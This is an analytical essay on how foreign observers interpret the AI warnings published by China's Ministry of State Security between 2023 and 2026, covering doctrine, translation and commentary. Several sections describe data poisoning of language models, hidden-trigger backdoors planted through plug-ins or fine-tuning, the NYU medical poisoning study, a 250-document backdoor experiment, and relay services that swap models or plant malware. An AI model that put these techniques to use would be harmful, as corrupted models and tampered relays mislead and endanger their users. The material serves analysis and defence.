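# How foreign analysts read the AI warnings of China's Ministry of State Security

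## The ministry, its public account and four ways to read its warnings

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian agency for spying abroad and catching foreign spies at home. It also guards Communist Party rule against what officials call subversion. Since 2023 it has addressed the Chinese public through an account on WeChat, the country's most popular social app, where it warns about artificial intelligence among other dangers. Foreign journalists and researchers follow these warnings closely because they have few other ways of observing the ministry, but they disagree about what the warnings mean.

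### An agency without a spokesperson

Party leaders created the MSS in 1983 by merging the Party's investigation department with the counterintelligence arm of the police. China was opening its economy, and they worried that foreign agents would arrive with foreign investors. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, stresses this domestic origin because many people abroad know the ministry only for hacking. Outsiders know little about the ministry. Estimates of its staff run from 600,000 to 800,000, and the higher figure goes back to an anonymous FBI official.

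For decades the ministry had no public presence. Gan's April 2024 CNN report, *China sees foreign threats ‘everywhere’ as powerful spy agency takes center stage*, traces the change through a hotline and website for tip-offs in 2015, an office for posters and animations in 2020, and a written interview with state media in 2021. Tsinghua University researcher Xie Maosong told the South China Morning Post, in *China spy agency widens remit as well as reach with WeChat*, that secrecy had given the ministry freedom to act, but that staying quiet also risked losing control of the official narrative.

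Two decisions in 2023 prepared the way for the WeChat account. In April the legislature passed a revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July. It widened the definition of spying and directed security agencies to mobilise the public. In May the Central National Security Commission, a Party body under Xi Jinping, approved a document on teaching the public about national security. The ministry opened its account on 31 July. Bloomberg's *China's Spy Agency Takes to WeChat in Espionage Crackdown* (2023) reports that the first post appeared the next day. Greitens translates the post's headline as a call for "whole-of-society mobilization" against espionage. The ministry promised to reward and protect people who reported threats. Later that year it described the account as a platform for promoting Xi's ideas on law and security and teaching them to everyone.

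The minister, Chen Yixin, has a physics degree, served as a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s and later led the Party in several cities, including Wuhan. From 2018 to 2022 he was secretary-general of the Party commission that oversees the police, courts and security agencies, and he took charge of the MSS in late 2022. At the commission he pushed officials to use social media, and Xie found the ministry's commentaries very similar to those on the commission's old account. According to Greitens, Chen described the purpose as "winning the online ideological struggle."

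Chen's ministry has a stake in AI and evidently wants China to have more of it, whatever it thinks of the technology's dangers. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) relays a report that an MSS working group under Chen had helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced AI chips.

### Posts for the public, essays for officials

The ministry publishes its warnings in WeChat posts and in essays signed by Chen. The posts are short and written for the general public. They may include a film or a comic strip, and they often describe a case that the ministry presents as real. The essays appear in Party and government journals. Their main readers are officials, who look to them for priorities and approved wording. One such essay contained Chen's call for an AI risk-control system, which China Daily covered in *Minister calls for AI risk control system*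 (2026).

Chen explained what the posts are for in one such essay, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, which he wrote in April 2024 for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. He listed the WeChat account under publicity, as a place to introduce theory, teach law and release information, and he asked for vivid stories that would help the masses understand the security services' "mysterious" work.

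A post is therefore good evidence of what the ministry wants citizens to fear, avoid or report, but much weaker evidence of what security officials discuss among themselves. If a post about chatbots leaves out the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, the writer may have thought the subject useless to a clerk deciding whether to upload a work file. The same omission is harder to explain that way in an essay that sets out tasks for officials. But much of the wording in such essays is formula that a minister has to include whatever he privately thinks, so analysts can learn more from an addition or a change of order than from a repeated phrase.

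The boundary is a little blurred. Some posts are political commentaries under the pen name Anping, which sounds like a Chinese abbreviation of "MSS commentary". Foreigners can also read *Qiushi* as easily as officials can.

### The doctrine, and a word with two meanings

Much of the formula comes from the comprehensive national security concept, a doctrine Xi put forward on 15 April 2014. (Translators also call it the "overall" or "holistic" concept or outlook.) Its central claim is that threats from inside and outside China are linked, so a foreign enemy can work through domestic unrest and almost any field of life can become a security matter. In *Learning From National Security Education Day*, the Jamestown Foundation found 16 such fields on a set of government posters and 20 in other lists, which add AI, finance, food and the polar regions.

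In his April 2024 essay, Chen ranks political security above the other fields, calling it "the highest national security". The term covers the safety of the Party's hold on power, the political system and official ideology. He mentions AI as a danger in a single clause, in a list of "non-traditional" risks that also includes biology and data. Elsewhere he urges the security agencies to adopt intelligent technology faster and to stop risks of every kind from spreading into politics. An official trained in this doctrine will ask how any new technology might weaken the Party. Political language is therefore to be expected in an MSS text on AI, even from an author who sincerely worries about technical failures.

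Translation adds a further difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and English has no single word for both. For years, Party leaders spoke of the need to ensure that AI is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", according to Sheehan (2024) in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. If *anquan* means "safe" here, engineers should build systems that behave as intended and that people can stop. If it means "secure", the phrase is closer to a demand for self-reliance, for technology that no foreign government can cut off or tamper with. Sheehan thinks the context mostly pointed to national security and sovereign control.

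Context can also support the opposite reading. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appears in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, while the same document covers AI-generated content in a different section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, though it remained unclear which ones.

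In *How China Sees AI Safety*, the China Media Project (2025) warns against generalising from such cases. Its main evidence is a set of standards from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because they draw on different documents that happen to use the same word. But readers can't tell what an MSS author meant just from whether an English translation says "AI safety" or "AI security".

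### Four explanations and the traces they would leave

The first reading is that the ministry is worried about AI itself. If so, its warnings should explain in some technical detail how AI systems fail, and they should appear soon after notable advances in AI as well as on the fixed dates of the security calendar. Chinese authorities should also adopt rules that match the warnings. Technical writing of this kind already exists in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysed a framework, released that September by the country's most influential AI standards body, in which experts set out AI risks, including loss of control, and ways to reduce them. The framework is a fair standard for judging what the MSS publishes about AI.

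If the warnings are counterespionage education, they should follow the ministry's stock story of a foreign agent in disguise, a careless or greedy citizen, and a hotline to call. In the video that Gan describes, the spy poses as a street photographer, a lab technician and a food-delivery driver before tip-offs from the public lead to his arrest. The ministry has also warned of hundreds of illegal weather stations sending data abroad. If AI is only the latest example in these lessons, a post about a chatbot would work just as well with a weather station in its place. *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, a Jamestown Foundation survey of 269 posts from 2025, found both this educational aim and a second aim, hostility towards the United States and the West.

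Other readers suspect that the warnings are meant to serve political control. If so, they should focus on what AI allows people to read, say and believe, and on foreign tools that Chinese censors can't reach. The ministry has criticized speech on other subjects, including in a post that attacked commentators who "denigrate" the Chinese economy. The political scientist Xuezhi Guo told Gan that talk of foreign threats also helps Xi shift blame for failed policies onto outsiders.

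Finally, a warning may be a message to rivals, above all to Washington. If so, it should include complaints about American dominance and replies to something a US official has just said or done, and there may be an English version. The Soufan Center, in *Declassified Intelligence as a Foreign Policy Tool in Great Power Competition* (2024), placed the ministry's public campaigns in this context. A clear example dates from February 2024, after the CIA's director, William Burns, wrote that the agency had more than doubled the share of its budget devoted to China in two years. The Ministry of State Security replied in Chinese and English with *You can do anything for intelligence* (2024), which accused the United States of "hegemonic, domineering, and bullying practices." Its opening lines mentioned talks with Washington about AI as a sign that relations were improving.

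The four readings can be combined, and most analysts hold more than one. Within weeks of the account's launch, Lau wrote in *Be alert* that it had two missions, enlisting the public and pushing back at Western criticism. Greitens told the South China Morning Post that the account might be largely for domestic audiences but would also have an effect abroad. In the same article, Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Party newspaper, suggested that the ministry wanted a bigger voice within China, a motive that could coexist with any of the others.

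This overlap makes much of the evidence less useful than it looks. A warning against an American chatbot fits education, political control and a message to Washington about equally well. A technical account of a Chinese model going wrong, with no foreigners involved, would be much more informative.

### A test case without AI

On 28 March 2024 the ministry posted a six-minute film about foreign consultancies that serve as cover for spies. In the film, as Cai describes it in *China’s spy agency warns foreign groups are using consulting ‘as a cover’*, a man travels back in time to stop his younger self from leaking information to one of these consultancies. The consultant wants to know the company's profits, the technical parameters of its products and how the air force uses them.

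The timing was awkward because Premier Li Qiang and other economic officials had just used the China Development Forum, an annual meeting with about 100 chief executives from around the world, to present the country as open for business. Greitens suggests that either the economic and security bureaucracies had failed to coordinate or the MSS was willing to contradict other officials in public.

She places the post during the forum, but Gan puts it several days later. Chinascope, in *Ministry of State Security Creates Short Film to Warn Chinese Companies*, dates Xi's own meeting with foreign companies to 27 March, the day before the film came out. That makes deliberate contradiction somewhat harder to believe, because Chen would have been undercutting his patron, Xi, as well as the premier. Xi may have seen no conflict. Hung Chin-fu, a political scientist in Taiwan, told Yang (2024), for *China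 Spy Agency Fingers Consultancies as Espionage Threat*, that Beijing wants foreign investors and also wants to keep core data out of their hands.

Dennis Wilder, a former US national security official, told Yang that the film's aim was "to inform and intimidate Chinese citizens." He thought it had little to do with investors. The film is only in Mandarin, and the person arrested in it is a Chinese employee of a foreign firm.

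Of the four explanations, education fits the film best, since the plot follows the stock story almost exactly. Wilder's intimidation adds an element of political control. Real concern also has some support, because the authorities had acted on the same worry a year earlier, when they raided the offices of the consultancies Mintz and Capvision and questioned staff at Bain. A message to foreign governments is the weakest explanation. Foreign companies were alarmed, but that is evidence of the film's effect and only weak evidence of its purpose.

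The ministry had by then shown that it could address foreigners. On 31 January and 1 February 2024 it published its first posts in both Chinese and English, which defended the Counter-Espionage Law against the charge that it was bad for business. (Greitens's main text puts them in December, but her notes give these dates.) In the post that Bauhinia reprinted as *Revision of Counterespionage Law* (2024), the ministry compared the Chinese law with American, British, French and Russian ones. This comparison was more useful to foreign executives than to citizens deciding whom to report.

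Greitens thinks the use of English may be a sign that the ministry is becoming more aware of its foreign readers. Li Wei, from a Beijing think tank affiliated with the MSS, told Global Times that the bilingual articles raise awareness at home and show the world China's determination (*National security authority accuses CIA of 'bringing suit against its victims'*, 2024). Five days after the Mandarin-only film, the ministry published in English again, answering American and British accusations of hacking in *Stop Slandering and Cyberattacking China Now!* (2024).

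## 2023 to 2025: AI as one espionage risk among many

The ministry first presented AI to the public as a branch of cybersecurity. In September 2023 Chen published an essay, "Strengthening National Security Governance in the Digital Era", in *China Internet and Information*, the official journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Liu's South China Morning Post report on the essay, *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, puts AI first in its headline but shows that Chen had other priorities. He called an attack on critical infrastructure the "biggest hidden risk" and described foreign hackers disrupting transport, financial markets and the electricity supply. He called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. He mentioned AI as an aid to "cognitive warfare", meaning efforts to shape what an opposing population believes, and as a source of new uncertainty.

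The ministry devoted a post to AI on 16 November 2023. The law firm Akin Gump, in *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), translated its title as "How to Resolve the National Security Challenges Brought by Artificial Intelligence". The Party-run tabloid Global Times published a detailed English account the same day, *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023). It reported the ministry's warning that AI could steal large amounts of sensitive information and help hackers attack chosen targets at any time. The ministry also said that AI, as an "efficient substitute" for human labour, could affect economic, social and even political security. Someone could cause traffic accidents by tampering with a self-driving system's data, or use the media to worsen the public mood.

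Nearly all these dangers involve a person or a government using AI to do harm. The exception is the effect on jobs, where AI causes problems because it works well. Even with lethal autonomous weapons, the ministry worried, according to Global Times, that they would hide an attacker's identity and widen the range of strikes. It did not raise the possibility that people might lose control of them.

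### One post in two newspapers

Cai covered the same ministry post for the South China Morning Post in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*. The two reports differ in ways that matter to anyone who follows the ministry only in English.

| | Global Times | Cai |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | AI may "greatly alter" the security landscape | "National security threats" from AI |
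| Political security | Mentioned, at the end of a list | Absent |
| Military risk | Autonomous weapons, with details | One word in a list |
| Data poisoning | Defined, with two examples | "Data manipulation" |
| Remedies | New technology, clearer laws, more vigilant companies, exchanges with other countries | Tighter laws, global governance, a crackdown on crime |
| Context | China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 | The same initiative, Chen's earlier warnings, the Xi–Biden summit |

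Global Times gave a more political version of the post than Cai did. Cai left out political security, which Chen's doctrine ranks above everything else, and the call to seize the "strategic initiative" in developing AI. Cai also mentioned that Xi and Joe Biden had met in San Francisco the day before the post and, according to the Chinese statement, had promised to cooperate on AI governance, but did not claim a connection. These changes make the post look more like a briefing on technology risks with a diplomatic purpose. The ministry may have been sending a message to Washington, since its post favoured international exchanges, but the date is the only real evidence for this.

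The translations also differ on how likely the danger was. In Cai's report, AI "may fundamentally change" the security landscape in the near future. Akin Gump has "likely to profoundly change" and the Global Times text has "very likely", although its headline uses "may". The South China Morning Post's print headline, *Spy agency warns of security risks posed by AI* (2023), left out the prediction. An analyst who wants to judge the ministry's alarm from its wording would need to use the Chinese original.

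### Chatbots enter the spy stories

Eleven months later, on 15 October 2024, the ministry gave citizens more practical advice. It warned that chatbots and writing tools store what users type, Global Times reported in *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024). It said AI could also piece together secrets from scattered data about people who do confidential work, and a foreign intelligence agency might steal the result. Hackers could listen in through smart home devices or track a connected car. The ministry added that foreign agencies were already using AI to write deceptive messages to companies and institutions that hold secrets.

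Most of this material passes the weather-station test from the previous section, because the lesson would be the same if another device replaced AI. The exception is a passage in which the ministry argued that recommendation systems enclose people in "echo chambers", which hostile forces could exploit for "ideological infiltration" of Chinese internet users. This concern is about what citizens read and believe, and it depends on how the technology works.

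The ministry's warning on 16 July 2025 was more political. It called AI a potential "hidden weapon" and, according to the Global Times article *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025), claimed to have found foreign forces using deepfakes (realistic AI-made video or audio) to mislead and frighten the Chinese public. The ministry also accused "certain Western countries" of running large numbers of accounts that exploit gender conflict and labour disputes to destabilise China. In that article, the ministry did not identify any particular video, account or government.

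Foreign governments may well do such things, but a citizen who accepts the warning has a reason to distrust any complaint about wages or sexism, because it might come from a foreign account. The ministry said the risk was greatest in the early stages of "sensitive social incidents", when people have little information and strong feelings. That is also when the authorities most want to control the story. Of the AI posts from these years, this one best supports the political-control reading.

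It also drew an ordinary privacy lesson from a fault in an open-source library that had let some users of a foreign AI model see other people's chat titles and, in some cases, names and payment addresses. The details match a ChatGPT fault from March 2023. If that was the incident, the story was more than two years old, which suggests that the ministry wanted to illustrate a standing lesson rather than respond to news about AI.

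In 2022 the CAC issued China's first two sets of rules specifically on AI, covering recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan explains that the safety evaluations they required were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. The ministry's warnings to the public about the same two technologies therefore match official policy, as one would expect if its concern were sincere, but they came two or three years after the rules.

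### How data poisoning works

On 5 August 2025 the ministry warned about the data AI models learn from. A language model learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word across an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web. Each prediction slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. Someone can corrupt the model without access to those numbers by publishing false pages where the software that gathers training text will find them. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system whose researchers have studied such attacks, describes hiding fake articles in a web page's code, where human visitors can't see them. One of the fakes was a study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A model that learns from enough such pages may repeat the false claim when asked about the subject.

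Data can also become corrupted without an attacker. In Zou's China Daily report *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (2025), the ministry described "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output becomes training material for the next, so errors build up. It expected polluted data to lead to manipulated financial markets, public panic and dangerous medical mistakes, and it proposed stricter supervision of data sources, risk assessments and regular cleaning. Zou's account of the ministry's post does not mention foreign spies.

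The ministry said that harmful output rises by 11.2% if 0.01% of the training text is false, and attributed this only to "research". A Chinese newspaper report by Chen Jie (2025), *啥？AI也可能被“投毒”* ("What? AI can be poisoned too?"), also leaves the research unnamed but adds a second result, a rise of 7.2% when only 0.001% of the text is false. The second result closely matches one in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a study by Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues at New York University, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, more than 7% of answers in that study contained incorrect information when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. The study is very probably the ministry's source, though the match for the 11.2% figure itself is an inference.

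The researchers started with The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, write convincing false articles about them. They put these articles into altered copies of The Pile in place of some of the genuine material, trained models on the copies and examined the answers. The models gave more bad advice on the topics under attack and also on other medical subjects. The researchers then reduced the dose to find out how little misinformation would still do damage. In a test with false claims about vaccines, Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes them as replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%. That took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and harmful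 content rose by 4.8%. (The gap between 4.8% and 7.2% at the same dose presumably reflects different experiments.)

The researchers measured harmful medical answers from models deliberately fed well-written medical falsehoods. The ministry cited the figure without this medical context, in a warning about low-quality data of every kind, including its effects on finance and public order, which the experiment did not test. The phrase "rises by 11.2%" is also ambiguous. If 20 answers in 100 were harmful before the attack, a relative rise of 11.2% would make it about 22, while a rise of 11.2 percentage points would make it about 31. TechSpot's wording could also mean that 11.2% of all answers are wrong.

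In any case, a percentage is a poor measure of the danger. Zou quotes an expert who puts the training data of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 14.8 trillion pieces of text. One ten-thousandth of that is about 1.5 billion pieces, or roughly three million articles of the length used in the vaccine test. An attacker might need far fewer articles. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, worked with two British institutes to train 72 models of four sizes. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size, however much clean text the models were trained on, but that 100 were too few. The trigger only made a model produce gibberish, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for more harmful behaviour or larger models.

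The ministry was therefore careless with its evidence, though the problem is real. Alber and colleagues also found that the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer could easily miss the damage. That finding is more worrying than the figure the ministry quoted. US agencies share the concern, and in May 2025 they had issued joint guidance on protecting training data, *AI Data Security* (2025), which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center hosts.

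### What readers made of the August post

The post had a technical subject and no obvious culprit, so readers could interpret it in several ways. Chen Jie, whose newspaper popularises science, treated it as consumer news. An engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences compared training data to a pupil's textbooks. Dong Jiwei, who heads a company's AI research institute, advised readers to put the same question to several chatbots and to check important answers with a professional. Dong said that contamination could result from deliberate poisoning or from careless collection and review.

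Zou's experts were closer to the security agencies' concerns, but they disagreed with one another. Zhang Xi, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, said that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the data in the world's large-model training sets, which pushes Chinese developers towards machine translations and other inferior material. Zhang also warned of attackers who insert content contrary to "core socialist values", citing foreign models that had produced separatist statements about Tibet. Notably, the state newspaper that printed a warning from the spy agency also quoted Shen Yang of Tsinghua University, who thought malicious acts were usually isolated and not part of a coordinated conspiracy.

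In *AI: from technology myth to security alarm*, Lan (2025), a columnist for a state magazine, interpreted the warnings as describing a "war of cognition" in which AI manufactures public opinion without human help. Lan then discussed American proposals for tracking devices and "kill switches" in AI chips, and complained that a major power was using AI security to contain others. Of the commentators on the August post, Lan comes closest to reading the warnings as a message to Washington, but Lan added the American material, which does not appear in Zou's or Chen Jie's account of what the ministry wrote.

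The regulatory news service MLex, in *China's intelligence agency cites foreign threats in power bank, AI ecosystems* (2025), saw "growing official concern" about consumer technology. The headline links foreign threats to both power banks and AI, but the foreign spies in the report come from a 30 July post about shared power banks, the portable phone chargers that people rent in Chinese cities. The Lao newspaper Vientiane Times, in *China's Ministry of Public Security warns of cyber data pollution*, wrongly credited the Ministry of State Security's notice to the ministry that runs the police.

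### Can the general reading of the account explain its AI posts?

Martin Purbrick's November 2025 survey of the ministry's account for the Jamestown Foundation covers 269 posts. These appear to be the posts from 2025 up to the time of writing, which would be nearly one a day. The threats they describe range from paid jobs filming military airfields to card games with "problematic maps" and smart televisions that show illegal foreign programmes. In one story, an attractive travel blogger asks a student in Tibet to film some locations. The student realises that several are near military sites and calls the hotline, and the ministry finds that the supposed blogger has approached more than 100 people. In another post, a researcher named Zhang sells secrets to a contact from a foreign university and ends up in prison, or at least in custody, while a Mr Liu becomes suspicious of a request for wildlife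 photographs and earns a reward for reporting it.

Purbrick thinks that, besides educating people and making them suspicious of the West, the ministry is trying to look more professional and legitimate, as security services in other countries have done on social media. He grants that the fear has some basis, writing "The paranoia is warranted" at the start of a note on two polished recruitment videos that the CIA released on 1 May 2025 for Chinese citizens.

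None of his examples concerns AI, so applying his conclusion to the AI posts is an inference. It fits the posts of October 2024 and July 2025, which described foreign agencies sending deceptive messages and foreign forces making fake videos, but it fits August 2025 poorly. The survey is more useful for judging how much of the ministry's output concerned AI. The ministry published at least two posts about AI that summer, and even ten times as many would have been a small part of the total. Its other warnings included one in January that told holidaymakers with access to secrets to distrust strangers abroad. Radio Free Asia relayed that advice in *How not to get seduced by foreign spies* (2025), along with the story of a man named Han who sold confidential documents to pay for a life of luxury.

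The ministry also used AI to present these lessons. The China Media Project describes "Agent 012339", an AI-generated presenter in MSS uniform whose badge number comes from the 12339 hotline. In his debut, he told the story of Dong, a corporate employee who resented his performance reviews and sent shipping data abroad, after which foreign parties intercepted the company's vessels. The China Media Project finds the young agent faintly ridiculous. The ministry's use of him suggests that it does not fear synthetic video as such, and is consistent with Chen's instruction to the security services to adopt intelligent technology faster.

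### Rising concern elsewhere in the state

Other parts of the Chinese system had begun to discuss larger dangers. Sheehan argued in August 2024 that concern about AI safety was growing in Beijing, citing scientists, the science ministry and the Party leadership. Gao Wen, who had once briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper in 2021 about machines that improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023. After the leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, an article in the *People's Daily* advocated research on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

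Sheehan was cautious about some of this evidence. China signed the declaration of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, for example, but it also had an interest in remaining part of international talks on AI. The MSS plays no part in his argument.

The ministry's posts would have added little to Sheehan's argument. They show that the ministry thought AI important enough to explain to the public, and the 2023 post shows that it expected AI to have large effects on national security. But that post came out less than a month after Xi's initiative and, in the English accounts, does not discuss human control. The October 2024 post came three months after the leadership's call and dealt with leaks, fraud and infiltration. The ministry's concerns are closer to those in an official explanation of the July decision, which Sheehan also cites and which mentions jobs, privacy and the norms of international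 relations. None of this refutes Sheehan, since posts for the general public are unlikely to reveal officials' fears about self-improving machines.

Chen's next essay on cybersecurity is a better place to look, because he wrote it for officials. It appeared on 16 September 2025 in a CAC magazine, apparently the same one as in 2023. According to *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025), Chen now saw the greatest external risk in countries that suppress China's technology industry and block its cooperation with others. He listed political infiltration, cyberattacks, espionage and terrorism, and called an unnamed country the world's largest "hacker empire". In Jiang's summary of the essay, AI comes up once, as leading a new technological and industrial revolution. The same month, the experts who worked on China's main AI safety framework were writing about loss of control.

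## January to August 2026: warnings about poisoned data, foreign models and AI in war

In spring 2026 the ministry began to warn about particular products and trades rather than AI in general. On 7 April it warned about tokens, saying that China's average daily use had passed 140 trillion in March, more than 1,000 times the level at the start of 2024, according to China Daily. The ministry seems to have confused two kinds of token. The figure is almost certainly for the pieces of text that AI models read and write, while the tokens that thieves steal are digital keys that prove a user's identity or authorise a payment.

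Commercial analysts also began reading the warnings. Trivium China, a research firm, and MLex sell analysis to companies that want early notice of what Beijing will do next, and both treated the ministry's texts as policy signals.

### Chen on AI in the Iran war

Chen published a long essay in *Qiushi* on 15 April. The summary in Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) gives his six threats:

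- subversion with foreign backing
- coercion by a hegemonic power
- separatism in Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang
- terrorism
- espionage
- the technology contest between great powers

Chen wrote that in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, AI was deeply involved in combining intelligence, supporting decisions, recognising targets, fighting and "cognitive warfare", and that this showed "the tremendous impact of AI on future warfare and human civilization." The AI he describes works as intended, so the danger for China is that its rivals have it.

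Trivium China concluded that the war had "freaked Beijing out" and made it more urgent for China to diversify its energy supplies, rely on its own technology and develop military AI. It also noted Chen's call for security work to move from reacting to "proactive shaping", and expected Beijing to keep building leverage over others. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) presents the essay more narrowly, as a sign of concern that military AI could change the balance of power and sharpen competition with the United States. The two readings are compatible, but Trivium's is a policy forecast, which needs more evidence than one essay can provide.

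Publication is no sign of alarm, because 15 April is National Security Education Day, when the minister can be expected to publish something whatever has happened that year. Chen also wrote for *Qiushi* in April 2024, and he could have listed separatism and espionage in any year. The Party generally treats *Qiushi* articles as political guidelines, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026), but that doesn't help a reader tell which parts are new and which are routine.

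In 2024, Chen gave AI a single clause. Two years later, he described five military uses of it in a war where their capabilities had only just become clear. This is fairly good evidence that he wanted security officials to think about AI as a weapon, but weaker evidence of a change in national policy, since *Qiushi* also publishes articles with a different emphasis. A month later, Yu (2026), who runs a state research academy for information technology, cited Xi in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasp the frontier of AI development and the competitive landscape") on AI as a driver of a new industrial revolution and on the need to develop it faster.

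The authorities' actions that year fit the rivalry reading well. The ministry's working group on AI chips also collected intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains, according to the report that Deccan Chronicle relayed in November. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) noted in May that founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies now needed official permission to travel abroad. The self-reliance reading fits slightly less well, because a country that smuggles in foreign chips still depends on them, at least for now.

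### The trade in AI answers

The April warning about data poisoning grew out of a television programme broadcast on 15 March, the annual consumer-rights gala of the state broadcaster CCTV, which devoted a segment to what state media call "AI poisoning". According to China Media Project (2026), CCTV had an industry insider use commercially available software to promote a smartwatch that did not exist, the Apollo-9, and AI assistants then recommended the watch. The software is part of a business called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which tries to get brands into chatbots' answers, much as search engine optimisation tries to move web pages up the search results.

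The ministry followed about five weeks later, on 20 or 21 April, with a post describing two methods. One was data poisoning with invented products, fake reviews and hostile comparisons. The other was planting a hidden trigger in the model itself, through plug-ins or extra training, so that a certain keyword or type of product brings up a prepared false answer. The ministry said an underground industry had grown up around these methods, with separate stages for writing software, generating text, registering accounts, posting in bulk and manipulating rankings. It said parts of the industry crossed borders, which made it "extremely easy" for foreign forces to exploit.

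The ministry then listed the harms, starting with political security. In a passage that Xinhua reissued on 6 July, it wrote that hostile foreign forces "may" use GEO channels to mass-produce political rumours and attack the Party. It also warned that false data could distort the statistics officials use to make decisions, and that bad recommendations could lead people to buy dangerous medicines or food. The ministry gave no example of a foreign government doing any of this, although in July 2025 it had claimed to have found foreign forces using deepfakes.

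The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, omits that "may" and lists "political and ideological disruption" among harms that the attacks "have already caused or are causing."

The new post blamed people who poison data for money, whereas the August 2025 post, in Zou's account, attributed the problem mostly to the mixed quality of material on the web. The new post also covered chatbots that search the web while composing an answer. An attacker can influence these without waiting for a developer to train a new model, which is probably how the smartwatch got through. The ministry didn't distinguish this from the poisoning of training data, but Lian Yunbo, a researcher at Yu's academy, told Beijing Youth Daily that people should. Lian said most GEO leaves the model itself unchanged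 and doctors the sources it draws on.

Trivium China (2026) fairly summed up the ministry's warning as "Model security is national security," but reporting on the trade suggests ordinary commerce. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the business had survived the exposure and even gained from the publicity. Sellers had only changed their wording, and now spoke of improving a model's "accuracy" about a brand instead of influencing its answers. Their keenest customers were small and new brands that could not afford big advertising campaigns, and makers of high-margin health products and cosmetics. A seller would ask a chatbot about a type of product, place its material, then ask again and count the job as done once the brand appeared.

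Existing law covered part of this. A Chinese newsletter on the data industry pointed to enforcement guidance from August 2024 on labelling AI-generated advertisements. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, told Zhang Miao and Wang Jingxuan (2026), in *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* ("Spear and shield in the battle over data"), that ordinary promotion is lawful but technical interference that makes a model produce false information is not.

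The political reading still has some support. A data annotator told Zhang and Wang that foreign models gave "ambiguous" answers to questions about China's ethnic groups, so the annotator's team looked for official sources and scored its training data for values as well as accuracy. For a Chinese developer, then, clean data partly means politically acceptable data. That month the ministry also published an article accusing foreign organisations of encouraging young Chinese to "lie flat", or drop out of the race for success. HRIC noted that censors removed many angry replies to it. The ministry may have mentioned hostile forces in the poisoning post more out of a habit of blaming foreigners than because of anything its officers had discovered about GEO.

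MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reported in early May that the CAC had begun a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, the second in two years, and had added data poisoning and AI agents to its targets. A subscriber who took the ministry's post as a sign of coming enforcement would have been right, but could have drawn the same conclusion from the television programme in March.

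### How an AI relay service works, and where it leaks

On 8 June the ministry warned about AI relay services. Ministry of State Security's *AI Transfer Stations*, the English version from the newsletter Sinocism, is itself the work of Claude, with human editing. A relay sits between a developer and the companies that run AI models:

1. The developer pays the relay and receives a key, a secret code that identifies the account. The developer's software then sends its requests to the relay's address instead of the model company's.
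2. The relay's server receives each request in readable form. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the relay is at the other end of it.
3. The relay attaches a key of its own and forwards the request to a model, which may be abroad.
4. The answer comes back to the relay, which deducts the price and passes it on.

In the Chinese text, the ministry identified risks all along this route. Relays keep what users submit, sometimes without proper encryption, and some sell it to other AI developers as training data. Some secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for. Others hide a backdoor that lets criminals put malicious code on the user's device and steal passwords or take control of the device. Some also send data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which might expose personal data, business secrets or even state secrets.

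All of this is technically plausible. Programmers paste source code and internal documents into these tools and often let them run commands, so a dishonest relay could do a lot of damage by altering an answer. The warning mentions no foreign spies, unlike the ministry's post from the previous day. Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography* (2026) reported that post, in which the ministry described foreign agencies paying people to take pictures at air shows, where rivet patterns can reveal how well a country makes stealth aircraft.

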